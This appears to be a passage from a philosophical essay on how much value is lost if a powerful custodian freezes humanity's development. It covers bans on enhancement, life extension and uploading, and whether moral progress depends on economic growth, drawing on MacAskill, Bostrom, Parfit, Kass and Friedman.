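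However, perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure does too. Welfare might also depend on the logarithm of income. If every tenfold increase in income added 0.2 to welfare, making everyone a thousand times richer would raise welfare only from 1 to 1.6.

People's choices also suggest a limit on how good an experience can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by years of neutral existence. Most people would probably take the ten years, which implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. This limit is very loose and depends on people's ability to imagine experiences they have never had. Evolution did not select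 for maximum happiness, so enhancement might make much better experiences possible.

None of this comes close to measuring *W*. Moments of ecstasy are a poor guide to whole lives, and Russell was probably exaggerating. Neither 1.5 nor 10 seems an absurd value for *W*.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make the fullest argument for a high *W* in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They do not discuss a freeze, but they argue that most comfortable futures fall far short of the best ones. In their "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, at peace, and free to live almost as they please. Science advances safely, nature recovers, and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even this world might achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

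They argue partly from history. Most societies since the beginning of agriculture have practised slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishment, often without noticing that anything was wrong. Animal farming may be a similar mistake today. Farmers keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions, and their suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare. A future society could make a mistake as large as these while everyone in it was content. It might ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural. Or it might fill people's lives with bliss but leave out knowledge and friendship, which would be a disaster if those matter in themselves.

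Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much damage one mistake could do by modeling the value of the future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one factor is so low. When they draw five factors at random from the whole range, the average product is about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

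Under this model, a freeze can lose most of the achievable value even if the society is already excellent in most ways. Suppose a custodian freezes a society that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth. Its value is the product of the scores, 0.066. If people had been able to find the flaw and raise the low score to 0.9, they would have reached 0.59, nine times as much. The freeze therefore loses 89% of the value they could have reached.

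### Objections to "No Easy Eutopia"

The conclusion depends heavily on multiplying the scores. Averaging the six scores in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example gives the society 78% of the greatest possible value, and perfecting every factor would give a *W* of only 1.3, whereas multiplying them gives a *W* of 47. Some goods seem to multiply, since chronic pain can spoil an otherwise fortunate life. Others can plainly make up for one another, so a society with mediocre art but excellent friendships has not lost nearly all of its possible value.

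*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the factors can't go below zero, although people could easily create futures worse than nothing. This matters a great deal here because a freeze rules out terrible changes as well as good ones. If free development had a 60% chance of producing a welfare of 10 and a 40% chance of producing −10, the average would be 2, and the freeze would destroy half the value rather than 90%. But a custodian might also freeze a world that was already bad overall, perhaps because of the suffering on its farms, in which case every extra year would make things worse.

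Another difficulty is that *W* should measure what people would actually have achieved, which may be much less than the best they could have achieved. If a great future is hard to reach, free people will probably miss it too. MacAskill thinks humanity is more than 80% likely to survive this century, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the same figures held for life on Earth, an open future would be worth about 8% of the best on average, so a guaranteed freeze worth 9% would be better.

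Even so, *W* can be high when success is unlikely. Suppose free people have a 5% chance of reaching a welfare of 100 and otherwise stay at 1. Their expected welfare is 5.95, so a freeze at 1 destroys 83% of the expected value, even though it would make no difference 19 times out of 20. Much of the loss from a freeze may come from losing small chances of large gains.

Most people's intuitions support the critics. Moorhouse and MacAskill define one future as more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the first and extinction is better than getting the second for certain. Hardly anyone would prefer such a coin toss to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but they think people misjudge how close their world is to ideal because they raise their expectations each time life improves. If they are right, that is a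 reason to distrust the intuition, but it isn't evidence that the best futures are many times better.

### What if value has an upper limit?

One can respect the intuition by supposing that total value has an upper limit, so that extra welfare adds less and less as a future approaches it. Let the value of a future with total welfare *x* be

1 − e^(−*x*/*k*),

where *k* sets how quickly value approaches its maximum of 1. If the frozen future has a total welfare of 2*k*, its value is already 0.86. An open future with ten times as much welfare has a value of almost exactly 1, so the loss from the freeze is 14% instead of 90%. A longer life for humanity would add just as little, which weakens the argument from safety in the same way.

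Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views with a limit are still demanding. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, then anything humans do makes only a tiny difference to the total, and over such a small range value rises in an almost straight line. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how the view treats bad things. If good and bad are capped separately, a small amount of suffering can outweigh a large amount of extra happiness once the good is near its limit. Only a view that subtracts bad from good before applying the limit is easy to satisfy, but it oddly implies that in a vast world where good and bad almost balance, a tiny addition of good can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

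These are real problems, but a person can avoid them by placing the limit on how good each life can be. *W* can then be small even though total value rises linearly with the number of lives. For a fixed population on Earth, this seems the more natural way to defend a low *W*.

Someone evenly split between two moral views can average them, as in the argument from option value, but the result depends on how she compares their scales. Suppose *W* is 1.2 on one view and 100 on the other. If the frozen future has the same value on both views, the loss is 98%. If the open future has the same value on both instead, the frozen future is worth 0.83 times as much as the open one on the first view and 0.01 times as much on the second, and the loss is 58%. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss several ways to set a common scale but don't firmly endorse any.

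### Flourishing, frozen or extinct

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the larger difference was between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was far larger, because killing the last 1% would also prevent most of the history that civilization could have had. Civilization was only a few thousand years old, and Earth could remain habitable for a billion years.

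One can compare a flourishing humanity, one frozen in comfort, and an extinct one in the same way. Over the same period, suppose flourishing is worth *W*, being frozen is worth 1, and extinction is worth 0. The gap between flourishing and frozen is *W* − 1 and the gap between frozen and extinct is 1, so the first is larger whenever *W* is greater than 2. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, a coin toss between flourishing and extinction also becomes better than a guaranteed freeze at that point. Someone might still refuse the toss because they think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

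Parfit's reasoning supports both sides of this comparison. In his nuclear war example, the survivors matter so much partly because they would have billions of descendants and partly because those descendants could achieve much more than people have so far. A comfortable freeze would preserve the descendants but prevent those new achievements.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom wrote that extinction, permanent stagnation and his other classes of catastrophe were "of comparable seriousness" because all of them would be "crushing" for nearly every future generation. But he defined "crushing" much as he had earlier defined "terminal", so the term doesn't cover a comfortable freeze.

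Bostrom's estimates of future lives don't settle how a freeze compares with extinction either. He calculated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people, at least 10^16 people could live lives of normal length here. Extinction would prevent all those lives, but a freeze that lasted as long could include all of them. Humanity might otherwise have settled the reachable universe, for which he gives lower bounds of 10^34 years of biological human life or 10^54 years of experience for minds running on computers. In that case, a freeze that kept people on Earth would lose nearly as much as extinction.

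For life on Earth alone, Bostrom's claim is about right if *W* is 10, since the freeze then destroys 90% as much value as extinction. If *W* is 2, it destroys half as much, and if *W* is 1.2, a sixth as much. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* finds it plausible that most of the harmful things that could be locked in would leave less than 10% of the value of the best outcomes. That would put *W* above 10 for most freezes, but this is an intuition about lock-in in general. A custodian that forbade only a few technologies might well be an exception.

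Percentages like these can also make a frozen world sound emptier than it would be. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the greatest possible value need not be barren or hollow. Today's world, with all its harm and pain removed, might be worth no more than that.

In a footnote to his chapter on trajectories, written after *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that an existential catastrophe leaves at most about a tenth of the value the future would otherwise have held. By that standard, a permanent freeze is an existential catastrophe only if *W* is about 10 or more. Beckstead's idea of trajectory change is useful for smaller losses. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), he argued that people who care about the far future should try to improve its trajectory in general, and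 should treat existential catastrophe as an extreme case. Bostrom replied that being locked into a "radically suboptimal" state already counts as an existential catastrophe, and that the concept works best when likely futures are either very good or very bad. Frozen futures may fall between those extremes. If *W* is 3, a freeze destroys two thirds of the value of the future, which is still well short of Ord's threshold.

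## What is lost if enhancement, much longer lives and uploading are barred?

How good human lives could eventually become may depend on whether people can change their bodies and minds. Enhancement could give them abilities that nobody has today, medicine could stop them from ageing, and uploading could move their minds onto computers. A custodian that feared rivals might ban enhancement and uploading but still cure ageing, since healthy 200-year-olds would be little threat to it.

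### Lives beyond present human reach

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) considers three human capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and the ability to appreciate things like music and humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people. He calls someone posthuman if at least one of these capacities greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. A person of ordinary intelligence who stayed vigorous for 300 years would qualify, so a custodian that cured ageing would already be allowing one kind of posthuman life.

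Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people alive today. He leaves aside costs, risks and effects on society. His argument about cognition relies on people who already have great ability, since they are best placed to judge its value. Gifted musicians, for example, seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music. If more ability is still worth having for the most gifted, it would be surprising if that stopped being true just beyond the best any human has managed. Bostrom admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He also notes that some people may be highly able because they wanted to be from the start, in which case their enthusiasm is weak evidence of the ability's value.

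Other values might lie completely outside present experience. A young child can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and Bostrom suggests that everyone may be just as unable to understand emotions that human brains cannot produce. He also imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. Nobody has explored any of it, but the tribe could reasonably expect to find something very valuable there.

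The valley analogy is a good reason to keep the way out of the valley open, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how much people would gain by leaving. If people keep every way of life they have now and gain new ones, the best life open to them can't get worse, but it might get only slightly better. The new possibilities would also include terrible lives, as Bostrom accepts.

Enhancement also benefits a person only if she remains the same person. Joe Bloggs would gain nothing by turning into Joseph Haydn if he lost his own memories and personality. Bostrom thinks a person is most likely to remain herself if she chooses each step, the changes are gradual and add to her abilities without removing any, and she keeps her memories, her relationships and many of her desires. He points out that every adult has already changed as radically by growing up, which nobody thinks is bad for a child. The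 comparison is fair as a point about identity, but infants, unlike adults, have no careers or marriages to lose. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for someone whose most important commitments rule it out.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom saw no reason to think that what we value is confined to our biological species, so humanity could evolve into something else without catastrophe. But he wrote that permanently ruling out such a change "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Whether it does depends on how much people could achieve as they are. Suppose welfare is 1 today, unenhanced people could eventually raise it to 4, and enhanced people could reach 10. A complete freeze at today's level would then destroy about 90% of the value of a long future, and a ban on enhancement alone would destroy about 60%. If unenhanced people could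 reach 9, the ban would destroy only about 10%, which would hardly be an existential catastrophe.

### A cure for ageing

*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) portrays ageing as a dragon that eats 10,000 old people every evening, and later 100,000. After centuries of failed attacks, people stop counting the dead and begin to defend being eaten as part of what it means to be human. When engineers finally kill the dragon with a missile, the king is distraught that they did not start sooner. Bostrom concludes that people have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing. He wants more years of health, since extra years of frailty would be pointless.

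Death certificates usually record diseases rather than ageing, so the number of deaths from ageing is an estimate. The fable's figure of about 70 lives a minute comes to 37 million a year, roughly two thirds of all deaths at the time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If the share is still two thirds, ageing kills about 41 million people a year.

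The 2026 paper also estimates what a cure would be worth to people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If their yearly risk of death stayed at the 0.07% or so that healthy 20-year-olds face in rich countries, they could expect 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Superintelligence could provide the cure but might also kill everyone. If *x* is the chance that it does, building it raises life expectancy when

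(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below about 97%.

*Full speed ahead*, by Häggström, finds the case for acceleration in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of his paper that he would not endorse its exclusive focus on existing people as his all-things-considered view. Their dispute is about whether to take the gamble of building superintelligence. Under custody somebody has already taken it, so a custodian that withheld a cure would deprive each person of about 1,360 years of expected life without reducing extinction risk. Many people would value those years at less than their full number. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

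Bostrom's posthuman essay describes a survey in which only 27% of respondents wanted to reach 100 or more, yet 64% said it would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol to get there. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. Old people evidently value life more than the young expect them to, though neither result is much evidence of how anyone would feel at 300.

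The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a life could go on too long. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) discusses a Karel Čapek play in which Elina Makropulos has used an elixir to remain 42 for 300 years. She has become cold and bored, and she refuses the elixir and dies. Williams argued that people have reason to go on living because of their "categorical" desires, which are not conditional on being alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. If Makropulos's character stays the same, he thought, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to a person like her, but if it changes until she has quite new desires, it is unclear why she should care now about that later life.

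*Would Immortality Be Desirable* (2012) sorts the criticisms of Williams into those that reject his standards for a recognizably human existence and those that deny people would run out of desires. Donald Bruckner makes the second kind of criticism, arguing that people forget, old desires return, and human ingenuity keeps creating new things to want. The philosopher John Martin Fischer adds that people can keep enjoying some pleasures, such as good food and music, if they space them out. Williams's worry about changing character also seems too broad, because it would apply to ordinary lives. An eight-year-old has good reason to want to live to 80, although she will care about very different things by then.

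The fable and "The Makropulos Case" conflict less than they appear to. Williams thought that death was usually bad for the person who died, but that Makropulos, bored at 342, was lucky to be able to die. This supports letting people refuse the elixir, but it doesn't justify withholding it from everyone at 80 because some may eventually become bored.

A freeze would make Williams's fears more realistic, though. Bostrom notes in his posthuman essay that an extremely long life can avoid becoming static or repetitive only if the mind keeps growing. Elsewhere, he wonders whether Beethoven and Goethe, if they were still alive and healthy, would have become rigid old grumps or kept growing as artists. Someone who lived for a thousand years with the same mental abilities, in a society where discovery had stopped, would be more likely to become rigid and grumpy. A custodian could treat the boredom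 with drugs, but the person's life might still be monotonous, as Bostrom recognizes in *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about life after technology has solved every practical problem. A ban on enhancement would therefore make a cure for ageing less valuable.

### Is an upload conscious, and is it you?

A ban on uploading could be a terrible loss or a lucky escape, depending on two questions that philosophers have not settled.

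| Is the copy conscious? | Is it the same person? | What a ban would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | People lose a way to survive the death of their bodies |
| Yes | No | Nobody loses a way to survive, but new minds that could have had good lives never exist |
| No | No | People lose some useful software |

In the second and third cases, a ban would also save lives if scanning destroyed the original brain.

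Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, so an accurate enough copy of a brain would be conscious. David Chalmers supports this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour never changes, so if her experience faded during the operation, she would go on insisting that it had not, which Chalmers finds implausible. John Searle held that simulating a brain no more produces consciousness than simulating a storm makes anything wet. Integrated information theory implies that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even while it simulated a brain perfectly, because under the theory consciousness depends on the computer's physical structure and not on its program. Asking the upload wouldn't settle the matter, since an unconscious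 copy would give the same answers as a conscious one.

A conscious copy might still be someone else. If the scan left the original alive, she and the copy would both remember her childhood, but if she were about to die, she would take little comfort in the copy's survival. Derek Parfit argued that she should, because what matters is continuity of memory and character, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person. Bostrom's conditions for remaining oneself through enhancement help a little. An upload could meet the conditions about keeping memories, desires and friendships, but a single overnight scan would not meet the one about gradual change, and the conditions don't cover a case where the original and the copy could both claim to be her.

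In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that this uncertainty makes it better to decline uploading. A person who uploads gains something if the copy is conscious but loses everything if it isn't, and by the time uploading works, medicine should also be able to offer her a long and healthy biological life. Agar calls this argument "Searle's wager".

The wager depends on that medicine being available. Suppose a custodian has withheld the cure for ageing and a patient has one year left. If she has a 5% chance of surviving as a conscious upload for 1,000 years, uploading gives her 50 years on average. Living people therefore lose far more from a ban on uploading if the custodian also bans longer lives.

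### What critics of enhancement want to protect

In "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls", Leon Kass (2003), who then chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, asks what would happen if everyone stayed as vigorous as a 30-year-old until they died. He expects the old would have little reason to make way for the young, who would take longer to grow up. He argues that people take life seriously because it is short, and that slow decline helps them accept death. He also thinks a world of long lives would be hostile to children. Arithmetic supports this last point if the population can't grow. A population fixed at ten billion has room for 125 million births a year if people live for 80 years, but only about 7 million if they live for 1,400.

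In *Life extension and the burden of mortality*, Sauchelli builds on criticisms by the philosopher John Harris and finds little substance in Kass's case against longer lives. That seems too harsh on Kass's argument about children, but fair on his argument about seriousness. People who expected to live for 1,400 years could still fail at things they cared about and lose people they loved.

Kass objects to drugs and devices that act on the mind for a separate reason. When a friend's arrival lifts a person's mood, she can see why she feels better, but a drug changes her mood without giving her such a reason. He fears that people who relied on these drugs and devices would no longer experience their feelings and achievements as their own.

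Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, objects to the desire to master human nature. He argues that people who see their talents as gifts have a reason to be humble and to share their rewards with people who were less lucky. If successful people could design their own abilities, they might think they owed nothing to anyone. Kass shares much of Sandel's unease but points out that nature's gifts include smallpox and Alzheimer's disease, so people can't decide which gifts to accept just by knowing that they are gifts.

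Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a nature that all humans share, and that enhancement might create groups too different to treat one another as equals. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that humans and posthumans could both have dignity. Bostrom may be right, but Fukuyama's concern is whether they would respect each other's dignity.

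Agar argues that what is valuable for someone depends partly on what kind of being they are. A radically enhanced person might find human sports, stories and even friendships trivial, and so lose much of what she had cared about. Agar accepts moderate enhancement because it would leave people close enough to their old lives to keep valuing them. Bostrom's posthuman essay answers this too, suggesting that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs.

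### Restraint or a permanent ban?

Kass writes that he wants only to open the questions. He said in an interview for SAGE Crossroads' *Ageless Bodies and Happy Souls* (2004) that *Beyond Therapy*, his council's report on enhancement, was educational and made no recommendations. Diana Schaub, reviewing the report in The New Atlantis, notes that it grants a very strong moral case for living longer and approves of two of the three routes it considers.

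Some of these arguments do support rules that bind everyone. Kass compares longer lives to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person makes a reasonable choice and everybody ends up worse off. Individual restraint can't solve that kind of problem. Fukuyama called for governments to regulate enhancement. But citizens can change their laws when they learn more. Nobody has lived in a society of healthy 200-year-olds, and a permanent ban would keep anyone from finding out whether Kass was right about it.

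A ban imposed from outside would also protect only part of what the critics value. Sandel wants people to be humble in using their power over nature, but people who lack that power cannot show restraint in using it. His argument that the talented should share their rewards with the less fortunate would still hold, because talent would still depend on luck.

A capable custodian could protect much of the rest without a ban. If it can stop everybody from enhancing themselves, it can probably also guarantee a decent life to people who prefer to stay as they are, and keep the enhanced from ruling over them. This would answer a good deal of Fukuyama's worry, and people who agreed with Agar could decline enhancement. The case for a ban is much stronger if the custodian is too weak to offer that protection and enhanced people would be likely to dominate or kill everyone else, but even then the ban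 is justified only until something safer is possible.

### Losses to the living and losses to possible people

A ban on life extension does the most harm to people who are already old or ill when it begins, because they are the most likely to die before a custodian changes its mind. Someone who is 90 at the start would almost certainly not live to benefit if the custodian lifted the ban 30 years later.

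Yet this loss almost disappears when one adds up welfare over the whole future. If ten billion people are alive at any time for a million years, they live 10^16 years in total, whether 125 trillion people live for 80 years each or about 7 trillion live for 1,400. Total welfare differs only if a year of a long life is better than a year of a short one, for example because a cure would prevent frailty.

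Existing people could also gain from enhancement if it came soon enough, but most of those who might benefit have not been born. Their case is complicated because a ban would affect who met whom, and therefore who was born. The people alive a thousand years into a freeze would probably never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the original decision to impose the ban did not make them worse off, a difficulty Parfit called the non-identity problem. The custodian would still harm them by refusing a treatment that they wanted and it could provide. But nobody suffers from the absence of the happier people who would have been born instead, so this loss counts only if possible people matter.

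The loss to existing people and the loss of possible people differ most in the case of uploading. If an upload is the same person as the original, a ban takes away a dying patient's last chance of survival. The rest of the loss is minds that do not yet exist, which account for nearly all of Bostrom's estimate of 10^54 years of possible experience. Someone who considers only existing people should therefore care most about the cure for ageing. Someone who gives possible people equal weight should care most about uploading, provided that uploads would be conscious and that the custodian wouldn't use the same computers to run equally happy minds of its own.

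## Does moral progress depend on economic growth?

A freeze might make people treat one another worse even if it never made them poorer. The earlier estimates of lost value assumed that welfare in the freeze stays at 1 forever. Suppose people instead became more hostile and unfair, until welfare fell to 0.8. The share of value lost would rise only from 90% to 92% if free people would have reached a welfare of 10, but it would double, from 17% to 33%, if they would have reached only 1.2. Moral decline therefore matters most to anyone who doubts that life could get much better than it is now.

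Moral progress usually means that people extend moral concern to more beings, tolerate those who differ from them, and build fairer institutions. Some philosophers doubt that it exists. Moral relativists, for example, hold that there is no standard outside a society's own values, so a later society can differ from an earlier one but can't improve on it. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2019) write in *Précis of the Evolution of Moral Progress* that moral progress was central to liberal thought from the Enlightenment through the nineteenth century but rarely comes up in moral philosophy today. Whether it depends on economic growth still matters to anyone who thinks that abolishing slavery was an improvement.

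### Friedman's argument

The best-known case that growth supports moral progress is the economist Benjamin Friedman's book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. His article *The Moral Case for Growth* (2005), based on the book, defines growth as a rising standard of living for the clear majority of citizens. An economy whose gains all go to the rich is stagnating by this definition.

Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, observes that people judge their living standards by comparison. They are pleased to live better than they or their families did in the past, and to live better than their friends, neighbours and co-workers. Friedman thinks each pleasure can partly make up for a lack of the other. When most people are doing better than they used to, and expect this to continue, they care less about outdoing their neighbours, so they have less reason to keep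 minorities out of good jobs or to begrudge help for the poor. When incomes stagnate, people can feel successful only by doing better than someone else.

Friedman writes that any society, however rich, risks losing its democratic values once most of its citizens stop feeling that they are getting ahead. He also argues that a country can become more tolerant and democratic while it is still poor, if its economy is growing. His example is South Korea, which grew quickly for about 25 years and, somewhat later, turned from a military dictatorship into a working democracy.

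The weakest step in Friedman's argument is the claim that the satisfaction of living better than one's parents can replace that of living better than one's neighbours. Friedman points out that richer people in a country are happier than poorer ones, yet average happiness does not rise as the whole country gets richer. This suggests that people compare themselves with others, but it doesn't show that they stop doing so once they live better than their parents did. Will Wilkinson, reviewing *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, called the book "magnificent and flawed" and complained of its "theoretical fragility".

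### The historical cases

Much of Friedman's evidence is historical. Americans attacked immigrants in the 1850s, mostly stopped during the industrial boom after the Civil War, and turned on them again during the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s. They became more welcoming when growth returned after 1900. After two downturns following the First World War, Congress passed the discriminatory immigration laws of 1921 and 1924. It undid those laws in 1965, in the middle of what was then the country's longest expansion. In Germany, the Nazi Party won only 2.8% of the vote in 1928, before the Depression.

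Friedman's largest exception is the United States in the 1930s. The Depression was the worst slump in the country's history, but American society became more open and its democracy grew stronger during the New Deal. He suggests that the distress was so severe and widespread that people felt they shared the same fate. That may be true, but it weakens the theory by allowing a slump to lead to either rivalry or solidarity. He also lists Bismarck's social insurance in the 1880s, the Asquith government's reforms in Britain before the First World War, and France's Matignon Accords of the 1930s as counterexamples.

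A historian who chooses both the reforms and the dates of each boom has a lot of freedom to find a pattern. For example, in the period of stagnation that Friedman discusses most, from 1973 to 1993, the median American family's income rose by only 0.3% a year after inflation. He connects this to a backlash against immigrants, a retreat from affirmative action and the growth of armed militias. But the share of Americans who told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people still rose, from 29% in 1972 to 48% in 1991.

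Friedman also predicted that China would move towards democracy if its rapid growth continued. Its people have become much richer since 2007, but it is still a one-party state.

### What the larger studies found

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to extremes*, studied more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. They found that far-right parties increased their vote share by 30% on average after a financial crisis, so a party with 10% would typically rise to 13%. They found no similar rise after ordinary recessions or severe economic shocks that were not financial. This fits poorly with Friedman's argument, since people lose income in those slumps too. Perhaps voters react to a financial crisis because it gives them someone to blame.

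The effect also fades. In a review for the think tank Bruegel, Cohen-Setton reports that the far-right vote is no longer significantly above its historical average ten years after a crisis. But economies usually recover within ten years, so this finding can't show what would happen if growth never returned.

*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one person or group tends to gain at another's expense. The researchers surveyed about 20,400 US residents on whether this was true of trade between countries and of relations between citizens and non-citizens, between ethnic groups, and between income classes. They also used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries to place themselves on a ten-point scale between the view that people can only get rich at the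 expense of others and the view that wealth can grow so there is enough for everyone.

Among 91,029 people in the World Values Survey, those who experienced faster economic growth in their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms. The statistical evidence for this link is strong, but the effect is small. Each extra percentage point of annual growth lowered a person's zero-sum score by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who grew up with 3% annual growth would therefore score only 0.011 lower than someone who grew up with none, or about a tenth of a point on the original ten-point scale.

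A freeze could have a larger effect than this. Chinoy and colleagues compared people in a world where growth was normal. Their method also removes any influence shared by everyone born in the same year, so it could not detect the effect of growth ending everywhere at once.

Zero-sum thinking is also an imperfect measure of moral decline. People who think this way want tighter limits on immigration, as Friedman would expect. But they also want more redistribution to the poor and more affirmative action for women and Black Americans, whereas Friedman expects stagnation to make people less generous. If stagnation increases zero-sum thinking, it may make people both more hostile to outsiders and more willing to tax the rich.

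Another test is whether growth makes countries more democratic. Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones, and in the 1990s a country twice as rich as another scored about 0.13 higher on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. But Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, point out that something in a country's history might have made it both rich and democratic. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, for example, but this doesn't show that Colombia would become more democratic if it got richer. So they compared each country with its own past.

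The link between income and democracy then disappeared. Between 1970 and 1995, across 102 countries, doubling a country's income went with a rise of only about 0.02 on the democracy scale, too little to distinguish from zero. No link appeared among 37 countries between 1900 and 2000 either. Income also had no detectable effect when the analysis included only the changes in income predicted by a country's past savings or its trading partners' incomes.

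Over the past 500 years, however, the countries that grew most also became the most democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues think that early differences, such as how Europeans governed their colonies, set countries on separate economic and political paths. They accept that income might affect democracy over more than a century, which matters here because a freeze could last far longer than that.

Other economists dispute the result. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to find no significant effect, and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* finds that income does affect democracy, but differently in former colonies than in other countries. The study by Acemoglu and colleagues is best read as a warning against assuming that growth brings democracy within a few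 decades. It imperfectly tests Friedman's claim because it measures average income, which can rise while most people's incomes stagnate.

### Is it enough to be safe and rich?

In Buchanan and Powell's account in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, growth matters only as a way of becoming safe and prosperous. They compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour of the water flea. Some water fleas grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect predators while developing, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Similarly, people tend to become hostile to outsiders if they grow up with signs that outsiders bring disease, violence or competition for scarce resources. Without those signs, hostility has little use, and it deprives people of the benefits of trade and alliances.

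This is why Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions, including public health, the rule of law and markets. They cite research that finds more bias against outsiders where infectious disease is common. They also cite experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which one player proposed how to divide money with a stranger, and both got nothing if the stranger refused. Players from societies with developed markets made much fairer offers than players from societies without them.

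In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use surveys from societies with 85% of the world's population to argue that economic development changes people's values in ways that make gender equality and democracy more likely. In *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values* (2007), Inglehart attributes much of this change to people growing up able to take survival for granted, so values shift as they replace older people who grew up less secure. If security stopped rising but stayed high, this shift would presumably continue for a generation or two and then level off.

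The evidence suggests that tolerance depends more on safety and plenty than on growth. Growing up in a faster-growing economy has only a small effect on zero-sum thinking, ordinary recessions don't strengthen the far right, and Americans became more accepting of interracial marriage while most incomes barely changed. But the two explanations are very hard to separate, because nearly every safe, rich society got that way by growing. No rich industrial society has gone without growth for several generations, so nobody knows whether tolerance would survive that.

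A rich custodian could provide most of the conditions on Buchanan and Powell's list. It could cure diseases, prevent wars and give everyone plenty to live on without letting the economy grow. Markets are a possible exception. If people got everything they needed from the custodian, they would have less reason to deal with strangers, and might lose one of the things that taught them to treat strangers fairly. The custodian could avoid this by letting people trade whatever they still made.

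### Rivalry over fixed shares

In a frozen economy with a fixed total, the zero-sum statement in the World Values Survey would be true, because nobody could get richer unless somebody else got poorer. In the 1960s, the anthropologist George Foster described a similar outlook in rural Mexico, which he called the "image of limited good". Chinoy and colleagues note that such beliefs arise easily where land, livestock and authority are limited, and that researchers have linked them to envy and accusations of witchcraft. But the villagers Foster studied were also poor, so we can't infer from them how people would behave if they had plenty and their shares were fixed.

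Much would depend on how the custodian divided its resources. The table works out what people could still gain from one another.

| How the custodian sets shares | What people could gain at one another's expense |
|---|---|
| Each person gets a fixed share that nobody can take | Status, public office and the best places to live |
| Each country gets a fixed total to divide | A larger part of the total, by excluding other groups in the country |
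| Humanity gets one total, split equally per person | A larger share each, by getting other groups to have fewer children |
| The people it likes get more | The custodian's favour, perhaps by informing on others |

Fixed personal shares would remove much of the motive for discrimination, because a person could not become richer by keeping someone else out of a job. They would also remove one objection to immigrants, who would bring their shares with them. An equal split of a fixed total would be more divisive. If a group that made up a tenth of the population doubled while the rest of the population stayed the same size, each person's share would fall by about 9%, and the majority might resent the minority's children.

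Friedman's theory predicts rivalry even under fixed personal shares, because nobody would live better than their parents had. People would compete for status instead of money. But a custodian could keep total income constant and still let each person's income rise with age, so that everyone kept doing better than they used to. Suppose everyone has 60 years of adult life, there are equal numbers of people at each age, and each person's income rises by 1% a year. People would start adult life on about 73% of the average income and finish on about 133%.

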